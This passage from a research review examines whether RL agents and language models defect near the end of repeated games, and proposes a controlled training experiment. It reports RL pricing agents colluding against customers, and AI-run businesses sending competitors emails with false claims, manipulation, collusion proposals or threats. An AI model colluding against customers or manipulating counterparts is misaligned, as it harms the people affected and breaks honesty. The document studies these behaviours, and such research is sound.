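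Using a network without memory instead of a recurrent one would remove the internal count, but it can also remove the agent's ability to reciprocate. Garrido-Merchán warns that comparing recurrent and memoryless agents in a repeated dilemma reveals differences in the strategies available to them, not in how they learn. A designer can include the previous pair of moves in the observation so that a memoryless agent can still play tit-for-tat. Alternatively, the designer can keep the memory and train on games with a constant chance of ending, which makes any internal count useless for finding the last round.

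### Marking time with moves and stock

Agents without memory can sometimes use their surroundings to keep time. Deverett and colleagues also trained a feedforward agent, whose network keeps no internal state between steps. It did learn, though more slowly and less accurately than the recurrent agent. After the first flash, it moved its gaze along much the same path in every trial, so where it was looking depended on how much time had passed. Deverett and colleagues call this "autostigmergy", in which an agent uses the effects of its own actions as an external memory.

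This trick is hard to use in the ordinary prisoner's dilemma. An agent that sees only the previous pair of moves has just five possible observations. If it and its partner both follow fixed rules based on those observations, one must recur by round six, and play repeats from there. The agent has therefore already seen whatever it observes in round ten, so it can't defect only in that round. Keeping track of the round this way also loses points, because the moves vary only if somebody defects.

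The airline sellers in Friedrich and colleagues' market had far more actions available, with fifteen prices each. Two sellers can produce 225 combinations of prices, more than enough for each of the 20 steps in an episode to have a different one. The researchers interpret the gradual rise in the DQN sellers' prices as a way of signalling cooperation. A seller could also use the rise to estimate how far the episode has progressed, because its observations include the previous prices.

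Unsold stock is a better indicator of the current step. When step 20 begins, each seller has 440 of its 8,800 units left if both have always charged the competitive price, and 1,865 if both have always charged the price that maximises their joint profit. A given stock can therefore occur at different steps if the sellers' prices vary between episodes. Most of this uncertainty disappears once a pair has settled into a routine, because prices alone determine sales in the model, and in test episodes the DQN sellers always choose the price they value most highly. Episodes that start the same way therefore proceed the same way and leave the same stock at step 20. A seller only needs to learn that cutting its price is profitable when its stock falls to that amount.

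This matters for two further experiments by Friedrich and colleagues. The sellers could not see each other's stock in one and could not see the time step in the other. The table shows the collusion index, where 0 means competitive profits and 1 means the joint maximum.

| What the sellers could not see | PPO sellers | DQN sellers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing hidden | 0.43 | 0.23 |
| The rival's stock | 0.41 | 0.21 |
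| The time step | 0.36 | 0.19 |

The sellers still colluded in both experiments, so collusion does not depend on a visible time step. Whether the DQN sellers still cut their prices near the end is unknown. Friedrich and colleagues report no significant difference in behaviour, but their published curves for these experiments show average prices over training, not prices at each step of an episode.

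The collusion index doesn't settle the matter either. Suppose that DQN sellers who can see the time compete fully in the last three steps and reach an index of 0.27 in the other seventeen, which gives the reported average of 0.23. If hiding the time had removed only the late price cuts, the index should have risen to 0.27. It fell to 0.19, so either the late cuts remained or the sellers also colluded less in the earlier steps. The second is realistic, because hiding the time also reduced collusion among the PPO sellers, who hadn't been cutting their prices at the end.

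Even if the late price cuts persisted, they wouldn't show that the sellers had a disposition independent of any cue, because each seller could still see its own stock. The researchers' maps of how sellers reply to different prices can't separate the effect of stock from that of time, because the researchers lowered the stock in line with the time step. The DQN sellers trained without stock limits cut their prices late, so they didn't need stock to track the episode's progress when they could see the time. Nobody has reported a version with no stock limits and no visible time, in which sellers could judge how far the episode had gone only from the previous prices.

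An experimenter could also test directly whether a trained seller uses its stock as a clock, by hiding the time step and reducing the stock to 1,200 units early in an episode. A seller with little stock and plenty of time should normally charge more, because it can sell everything at a higher price. If the seller cut its price instead, it would be treating low stock as a sign that the end was near.

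### Counting in a prompt

A language model that plays from a written history can find its place in the game by counting the listed moves. Deleting the words "round 7" does not prevent this, since every round makes the text longer. *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World* (2025) points out that a model can observe how many tokens (small pieces of text) it has received and produced. Judging time in seconds is much harder. Garikaparthi (2026), in *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, asked models to predict how long various tasks would take them, and their estimates were four to seven times too long. That error would matter in a game that stops after ten minutes, but not in one that stops after ten rounds.

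The current round number is of little use to a model that doesn't know the total. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026), two models decide in each period whether to attack each other. The program stops after ten periods at most, but the prompt describes the number only as unknown. Each model is shown the current period number, its own earlier actions and messages, and its earlier reasoning, which may include speculation about when the game would end. An agent trained on hundreds of such games could learn that play never continues past period ten. A prompted model's parameters don't change between games, so it can only guess, perhaps from descriptions of other ten-round experiments in its training data.

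This may be why cooperation continued in Pechon-Elkins and Chun's fifteen-round game with a hidden length, even though the models could see the round number. Displaying the round number would be a much more serious leak in experiments like those of Piche and colleagues, whose models trained on ten-round games.

Models may also fail to use timing information they are given. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (2025) tested whether models consider the time between messages when deciding whether to use a tool, such as looking up information again. Stating the elapsed time in each message did not bring most models' decisions closer to people's preferences, and it improved the others' agreement by at most 4 percentage points. A model that keeps cooperating in a game with a visible round number may therefore not be tracking the rounds, so its cooperation is weak evidence that it has no inclination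 to defect at the end.

A longer history can also change a model's behaviour for reasons unrelated to the end of the game. *The Memory Curse* tested seven open models in four social dilemmas and varied how many past rounds they could see, from none to 80. The odds of another round were known and constant, so a longer history did not signal that the end was near. According to the paper's subtitle, "expanded recall erodes cooperative intent". If this also happens as the history builds up within a single game, cooperation will decline towards the end of a game with a hidden horizon. That decline will look like endgame defection even though the model has no information about when the game will stop.

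Showing the model only the latest round would deal with both problems. If the prompts also left out the round number and the model's earlier reasoning, they would all have the same length and layout from round two onwards. The model could still reciprocate by copying its partner's last move. But a shorter history may change how much the model cooperates, so the comparison game with a stated horizon should also show only the latest round.

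## Whether late defection carries over to new settings, and an experiment that would tell

An agent with a disposition to defect late should also defect late in other games, including games with different rules or a different length. Three recent studies followed language models through a series of games or through long dealings with the same rivals, and none shows late defection carrying over. But the models' parameters stayed fixed in all three studies, so the models could carry forward only text they could read. The results are therefore weak evidence about how training on a game would affect behaviour in later ones.

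### Lessons from short games

Madmoun and Lahlou, in *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, put four open language models through a curriculum of games. The models first played a three-round prisoner's dilemma for two players, then a three-round version for four players, then a short public goods game. The final stage was a ten-round public goods game in which players could punish each other, and each token spent on punishment took three from the target. After each stage, Claude Opus 4.1 read the results and wrote a lesson of two or three sentences, which the software added to all later prompts.

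Madmoun and Lahlou print a lesson Claude wrote about a two-player game in which the models cooperated at first and defected in the last round. In it, Claude advised either cooperating unconditionally or defecting from round one. When cooperation among four players also collapsed in round three, Claude concluded that defecting from round one was the dominant strategy. Claude's written advice thus extended defection from the last round to the first. In the ten-round game, a DeepSeek model cited these lessons as its reason for defecting immediately, although it now had more rounds ahead and could punish defectors.

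The table shows average payoffs in the final game.

| Before the ten-round game | Average payoff (tokens) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 211.7 |
| Short public goods game only | 199.0 |
| All three games in random order | 182.0 |
| All three games in the planned order | 153.6 |
| All three games, with neutral lessons | 251.1 |

The neutral lessons were generic advice, such as to consider the options carefully. Since the games were the same, the content of Claude's lessons must have caused the damage. Madmoun and Lahlou found pessimism carried over from earlier games in 62 per cent of the reasoning they coded after the full curriculum, and in less than 5 per cent with neutral lessons.

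However, payoffs are a poor measure of cooperation in this game. Players who contribute nothing and never punish keep 200 tokens each, so an average of 153.6 means that punishment reduced payoffs by at least 46 tokens per player. The paper reports a cooperation rate of zero for both the full curriculum and the version with neutral lessons, but an average payoff of 251.1 requires contributions of at least 8.5 tokens per player per round. Contributions declined fastest after the full curriculum, so the lessons probably reduced cooperation, but the 27 per cent loss in payoffs also includes the effect of punishment.

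Late defection did not depend on the curriculum. Madmoun and Lahlou report that contributions commonly collapsed in the final round in every condition, including the control group that had played no earlier games. The lesson the models took from the short games gave them a reason to defect early. That lesson was in the prompt, so it acted as a cue that an experimenter could delete.

### From one match to the next

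People start to defect earlier as they play more games with a known horizon. In *SODE*, Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026) looked for the same shift in five open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Five copies of a model formed a group, and in each episode every pair played one match, which the prompt described as lasting exactly ten rounds. Before later episodes, the agents received an anonymous record of the earlier ones. Jung and colleagues tracked the round in which a player first defected, scoring it as 11 if the player never did.

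The human pattern did not clearly appear. Some models defected early at random or switched between cooperation and defection, so their first defection was a poor guide to their endgame behaviour. Unravelling could have happened without showing up in this measure.

The reasoning of one model, Qwen3-8B, suggests another difficulty. In a separate 30-round test, it estimated the probability p that its partner would cooperate and compared the expected payoff of cooperating, 3p, with that of defecting, 4p + 1. Defecting has the higher expected payoff for any p, in every round. A model that reasons this way considers only the current round, so the number of rounds left does not affect its choice, and it cooperates too little early on for its cooperation to fall much later.

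Jung and colleagues then added a sentence reminding the model that the best move in a single round may not bring the highest total score. Qwen3-8B cooperated more and made its first defection later, while Llama-3.1-8B changed little. The reminder changed neither the payoffs nor the horizon, so a cue other than the stated length can also change when a model defects. But two of the five agents in these groups had instructions to stay cooperative and not to exploit the final rounds, and the reminder might work less well in groups without such agents.

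### A year of trading

In *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*, Li, Acquisti and colleagues (2026) studied language models that ran competing vending-machine businesses for a simulated year. The 20 simulations involved 13 models and produced 2,583 emails between competitors. An automated classifier labelled 12.6 per cent of the emails misaligned, meaning they contained a false factual claim, manipulation, collusion or a threat.

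In the study by Li and colleagues, the odds that an email was misaligned fell by about 10 per cent every 30 days (odds ratio 0.895, 95 per cent interval 0.836 to 0.959), which over a year reduces them to about a quarter of their starting value. If 20 per cent of emails were misaligned on the first day, about 6 per cent would be on the last. Li and colleagues had expected misaligned emails to become more common over the year, partly because people defect more as a known end approaches.

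Li and colleagues offer three explanations that they could not separate. The agents may have tested their competitors early on and then settled into a routine. They may have wound down their strategic dealings as the end approached. Or the worst-behaved businesses may have gone bankrupt, leaving better-behaved ones to write the later emails. Bankruptcy cannot account for the whole decline, because the decline was at least as steep within individual agents. Simulations of different lengths could help separate the other two explanations, since settling into a routine depends on the days elapsed and winding down depends on the days remaining.

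This decline is weak evidence against endgame defection. The analysis fitted a single trend to the whole year, which could easily hide a burst of bad behaviour in the last week. It also measured misaligned emails, which are not the same as defections. About 65 per cent of them made false claims, and an audit of the reasoning behind 131 such emails confirmed no cases of deliberate deception. About another 21 per cent proposed or hinted at collusion, in which competitors cooperate at their customers' expense. If these proposals became rarer towards the end, the agents were cooperating less with each other, as in endgame defection.

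### One model, three kinds of training

To test for a disposition, an experimenter has to change the training. The experiment could use four policies based on one open language model: the model before training and three copies, one trained on games of exactly ten rounds, one on games of exactly twenty, and one on games of random length, where each round has a one-in-ten chance of being the last. The training prompts would give the true length or odds.

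The experiment could use the method that Piche and colleagues used to train language models on the prisoner's dilemma, but the partner should be a program that plays tit-for-tat. Their models learned to defect throughout when trained against copies of themselves with ordinary reinforcement learning, which leaves no endgame to study. Against tit-for-tat, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a model earns most by defecting only in the last round of a fixed-length game and by always cooperating in a random-length game.

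All three versions should train on the same number of games, so that the two fixed-length policies play the same number of last rounds. About 39 per cent of the random-length games reach round ten and 14 per cent reach round twenty, so the random-length policy also trains on both rounds.

If the starting model already defects whenever the prompt announces the last round, as Gemini 3 Pro did, training can hardly strengthen the effect. Teo's largest Qwen model usually kept contributing after such an announcement, so it would leave more room for training to create late defection. A second starting model that already defects would show whether training on random game lengths can remove that behaviour. A small network would take less compute to train but would be harder to interpret. If its input for the stated length has always been 10, training has given it no basis for treating that number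 as a length.

After training, the experimenter keeps the parameters fixed and varies three things independently:

- **Stated length.** The prompt gives the length as ten rounds or twenty, or doesn't mention it.
- **Elapsed rounds.** The software supplies a history of nine or nineteen rounds of mutual cooperation and asks for the next move.
- **True length.** The program stops the game after that move or continues for five more rounds.

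A prompt that gives the length as ten rounds and then lists nineteen would contradict itself, so five combinations of stated length and elapsed rounds remain. Crossing these with two true lengths and four policies gives 40 cells. Each cell also needs a comparison with one fewer round of history, to measure the final-round drop.

The model moves before it is told whether the game will continue, so the game's true length should not affect its move. The experiment includes true length as a check. If moves differ between games that stop and games that continue, the software is either leaking information or recording the moves incorrectly.

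Supplying the history puts every policy in the same situation, even one that would have defected in round six. But a model may respond differently to a history it did not produce, so some games should start from round one. If those games end at random, few will reach the later rounds. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) describes a solution: the first 200 rounds are guaranteed, and the game can end only after that. Twenty guaranteed rounds would be enough here, provided the prompt doesn't mention the guarantee.

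### What each explanation predicts

The table lists the policies that should defect in each situation. "10" and "20" stand for the policies trained on games of ten and twenty rounds, and "all" includes the random-length policy and the untrained model.

| Explanation | Round 10, stated length 10 | Round 10, stated length 20 | Round 10, no stated length | Round 20, stated length 20 | Round 20, no stated length |
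|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disposition: training stored a round number | 10 | 10 | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| Cue: an announced last round is enough | all | none | none | all | none |
| Mixed: fixed-length training taught the model to exploit an announced last round | 10 and 20 | none | none | 10 and 20 | none |
| Mixed: the announcement works only in the round learned in training | 10 | none | none | 20 | none |
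| Mixed: a stored round number or an announcement is enough | all | 10 | 10 | all | 20 |
| Artefact: the software records failed answers as defections | all | all | all | all, more often | all, more often |

The ten-round policy is especially informative when the prompt states twenty rounds. If it defects in round ten, it is following a round number from training and disregarding the prompt. If it defects only when the prompt announces ten rounds, the announcement matters, and comparison with the other policies shows where the response came from. The response existed before this training if all four policies share it, and came from training on fixed lengths if only the two fixed-length policies show it.

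The table has no row for the other version of the artefact explanation, in which late defection results from the fixed length of the training games. This version concerns how the behaviour arose, so it is compatible with several of the other explanations. It predicts that late defection appears after fixed-length training but not after random-length training, provided the random-length policy still cooperates in the early rounds.

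One prediction is uncertain because the ten-round policy has never reached round twenty. It might have learned to defect in round ten alone, as assumed in the table, or from round ten onward.

Existing studies fill only a few of these cells, and they use different models. Affonso tested models in the tenth round of a game they were told would last ten rounds, while Pechon-Elkins and Chun tested other models without telling them the game's length. Neither trained any model on the game, so their results count only as results for the untrained policy.

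The trained policies should also play a game they weren't trained on, such as a ten-round public goods game. If the ten-round policy stops contributing in round ten and the untrained model doesn't, late defection has carried over. If both contribute to the end, the policy may have learned something specific to the prisoner's dilemma or to its prompt.

### Ruling out other causes

A model can count the rounds in its history, so a further set of tests should show it only the latest round. If the ten-round policy had been defecting in round ten without being told the game's length, it should now be unable to do so. Another version could describe each round in twice as many words. A model that then defects around round five is responding to the amount of text rather than the number of rounds.

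Some late defection has nothing to do with the end of the game. In *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube describe a game in which a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model cooperated with an unconditional cooperator for seven rounds and defected for the remaining 23. The prompt always gave a 70 per cent chance of another round, so the model had no reason to think the end was approaching. Its reasoning in other rounds suggests that it defects once it recognises that its partner never retaliates. In a ten-round game, the same behaviour would look like endgame defection starting in round eight.

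Ye and colleagues tested models against tit-for-tat, an unconditional cooperator, an unconditional defector and a partner that moves at random. The same partners would be sensible here. The tests have to start from round one. After nine rounds of mutual cooperation, tit-for-tat and an unconditional cooperator have produced the same history, so the model cannot distinguish them. To find out whether a model defects because it expects its partner to defect, the experimenter could reveal the partner's cooperative move before the model chooses, much as Reuben and Suetens did with people.

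The actions should have neutral names, and the software should reassign them at random in every game, including during training. Otherwise, a policy could learn to answer "B" in round ten. A stricter test swaps familiar names. *Impact of Task Phrasing on Presumptions in Large Language Models* (2026) includes a prompt that swaps the consequences of "cooperate" and "defect". A model should swap its answers too if it follows the payoffs, but not if it responds to the words.

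If the agent learns by estimating future values, which the models of Piche and colleagues do not, the experimenter also needs to train one version that treats the last round as a true end and another that treats it as an interruption. For any language model, the experimenter should report failed answers separately for each round instead of recording them as defections.

The model must reason in writing in every cell of the experiment or in none. In Tirapongprasert and colleagues' games against tit-for-tat, where cooperation was the best reply, the model's average probability of cooperating fell from 71 per cent before reasoning to 35 per cent after it. Comparing a policy that answers immediately with one that reasons first would therefore mix the effect of reasoning with the effect of training.

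### How many games

The number of games depends on how large a difference the experiment should be able to detect. The usual standard is 80 per cent power at the 5 per cent level. If there is no real difference, the test wrongly reports one 5 per cent of the time, and if a difference of the chosen size exists, the test detects it 80 per cent of the time. For two cooperation rates p₁ and p₂, the number of games needed in each arm is approximately

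7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

For rates of 50 and 10 per cent, the bracket is 0.25 + 0.09 = 0.34 and the squared difference is 0.16, which gives 17 games. The table also shows the number of games needed at a stricter 1 per cent level, which allows for five planned comparisons.

| Cooperation rates to tell apart | Games per arm, 5% level | Games per arm, 1% level |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 10% | 17 | 25 |
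| 40% and 10% | 29 | 43 |
| 30% and 10% | 59 | 88 |
| 20% and 10% | 197 | 292 |

The approximation is rough for small samples, and a common correction raises the 17 to about 25. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents* used 20 games per condition, and Ye and colleagues used 30. An experiment with 30 games per condition can reliably distinguish 40 per cent cooperation from 10 per cent, but it will often miss a fall from 20 per cent to 10 per cent.

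Testing the mixed explanations takes more games, because it means comparing an announcement's effect on one policy with its effect on another. Suppose the announcement lowers cooperation from 90 to 50 per cent in the ten-round policy and leaves it at 90 per cent in the untrained model. Detecting this difference takes about 26 games in each of the four cells (each policy with and without the announcement). If the announcement lowers cooperation in the ten-round policy only to 80 per cent, it takes about 340 games per cell.

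Testing takes little compute because each supplied history requires only one move from the model. Even 200 games in each of the 40 cells come to only 8,000 moves, or 16,000 with the comparisons one round earlier. The games in a cell must be able to turn out differently, though, because repeating an identical prompt adds no information if the model always gives its most probable answer.

### How many training runs

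Thousands of games with one trained policy can establish how that policy behaves, but not what the training method usually produces. Training involves chance, for example in which moves the model tries, and researchers control this with a number called the seed. The same method can produce different policies from different seeds. In one of Piche and colleagues' negotiation games, two of eight runs ended in permanent defection.

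Suppose that half of all training runs on ten-round games produce a policy that always defects in round ten, and the other half produce one that always cooperates. An experimenter who trains one policy and plays 1,000 games with it will measure a round-ten cooperation rate of either 0 or 100 per cent, with a very narrow margin of error. The average for the training method is 50 per cent, and the experimenter cannot discover this by playing more games with the same policy.

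Less extreme variation causes the same problem. If the average cooperation rate is 50 per cent and varies between runs with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, 5 runs of 40 games each give an average with a standard error of about 9.5 points. Playing 4,000 games per run only reduces this to 8.9 points. Spreading the original 200 games over 20 runs reduces it to 5.5 points.

For claims about training, the sample size is therefore the number of runs. With the same variation between runs and many games in each, detecting a difference of 40 percentage points between two training methods takes about 6 runs per method, a difference of 20 points about 17, and a difference of 10 points about 64. If every run produced a policy that either always or never defects late, the numbers in the table of games would apply to runs.

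Seventeen runs for each of the three kinds of training would make 51 runs, which is easy with small networks but expensive with large language models. A study with only two or three runs per method can still report how those policies behave in the 40 cells, but it cannot attribute a moderate difference between the policies to the length of the training games. The untrained language model needs no repeated training because it is a single fixed starting point.

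### Reading the model while it decides

A model's moves do not show whether it cooperated in the last round because it overlooked the end or because it noticed the end and cooperated anyway. In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, an OpenAI model noticed that the game was likely to end and still cooperated.

Tirapongprasert and colleagues used methods that could help separate these cases. They cut off the model's written reasoning after each sentence, asked a multiple-choice question about the partner's strategy or the next move, and read the probability of each answer. They also deleted single sentences to see how the later text changed, and used a Jacobian lens, which estimates which words an internal state is steering the model towards. In one round against tit-for-tat, the lens showed "exploit" 605 tokens before the model wrote the word.

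Across 250 games, the model's view of its partner tended to change before its intended move did. The questions did not cover how many rounds remained, and with a constant 70 per cent chance of another round, there was no known last round. But an experimenter could use the same method to ask how many rounds remain. If the ten-round policy became confident in round ten that none remained, although the prompt gave no length, it would probably have learned to count. If the untrained and trained models recognised an announced last round equally well but only the trained one defected, training would have changed the response to the last round, not the ability to recognise it.

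Such readings can mislead in two ways. First, asking the model about the remaining rounds may prompt it to work out something it would otherwise have ignored. Second, a reading that seems to detect the last round may detect only that the history contains nine rounds, since the two always coincide in ten-round games. The test prompts allow a check on the second problem, because they pair nine past rounds with a stated length of ten, a stated length of twenty, or no stated length.

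Even an accurate reading would not prove that the model uses the information. To test that, the experimenter has to change the internal state. One way is to record the state while the model reads a prompt for round ten of ten, and insert it while the same model reads a prompt for round ten of twenty. If the model then defects, the inserted state is enough to trigger late defection even when the prompt doesn't say that the game is ending. Inserting a state from round nine of ten would test whether the disruption alone causes the defection. Tirapongprasert and colleagues suggest intervening on internal states as a next step, but they would target the model's fixed beliefs about its partner. The experimenter should also repeat the procedure with fresh prompts, because the component that Lekeas and Stamatopoulos used to control cooperation had little effect when they derived it again.
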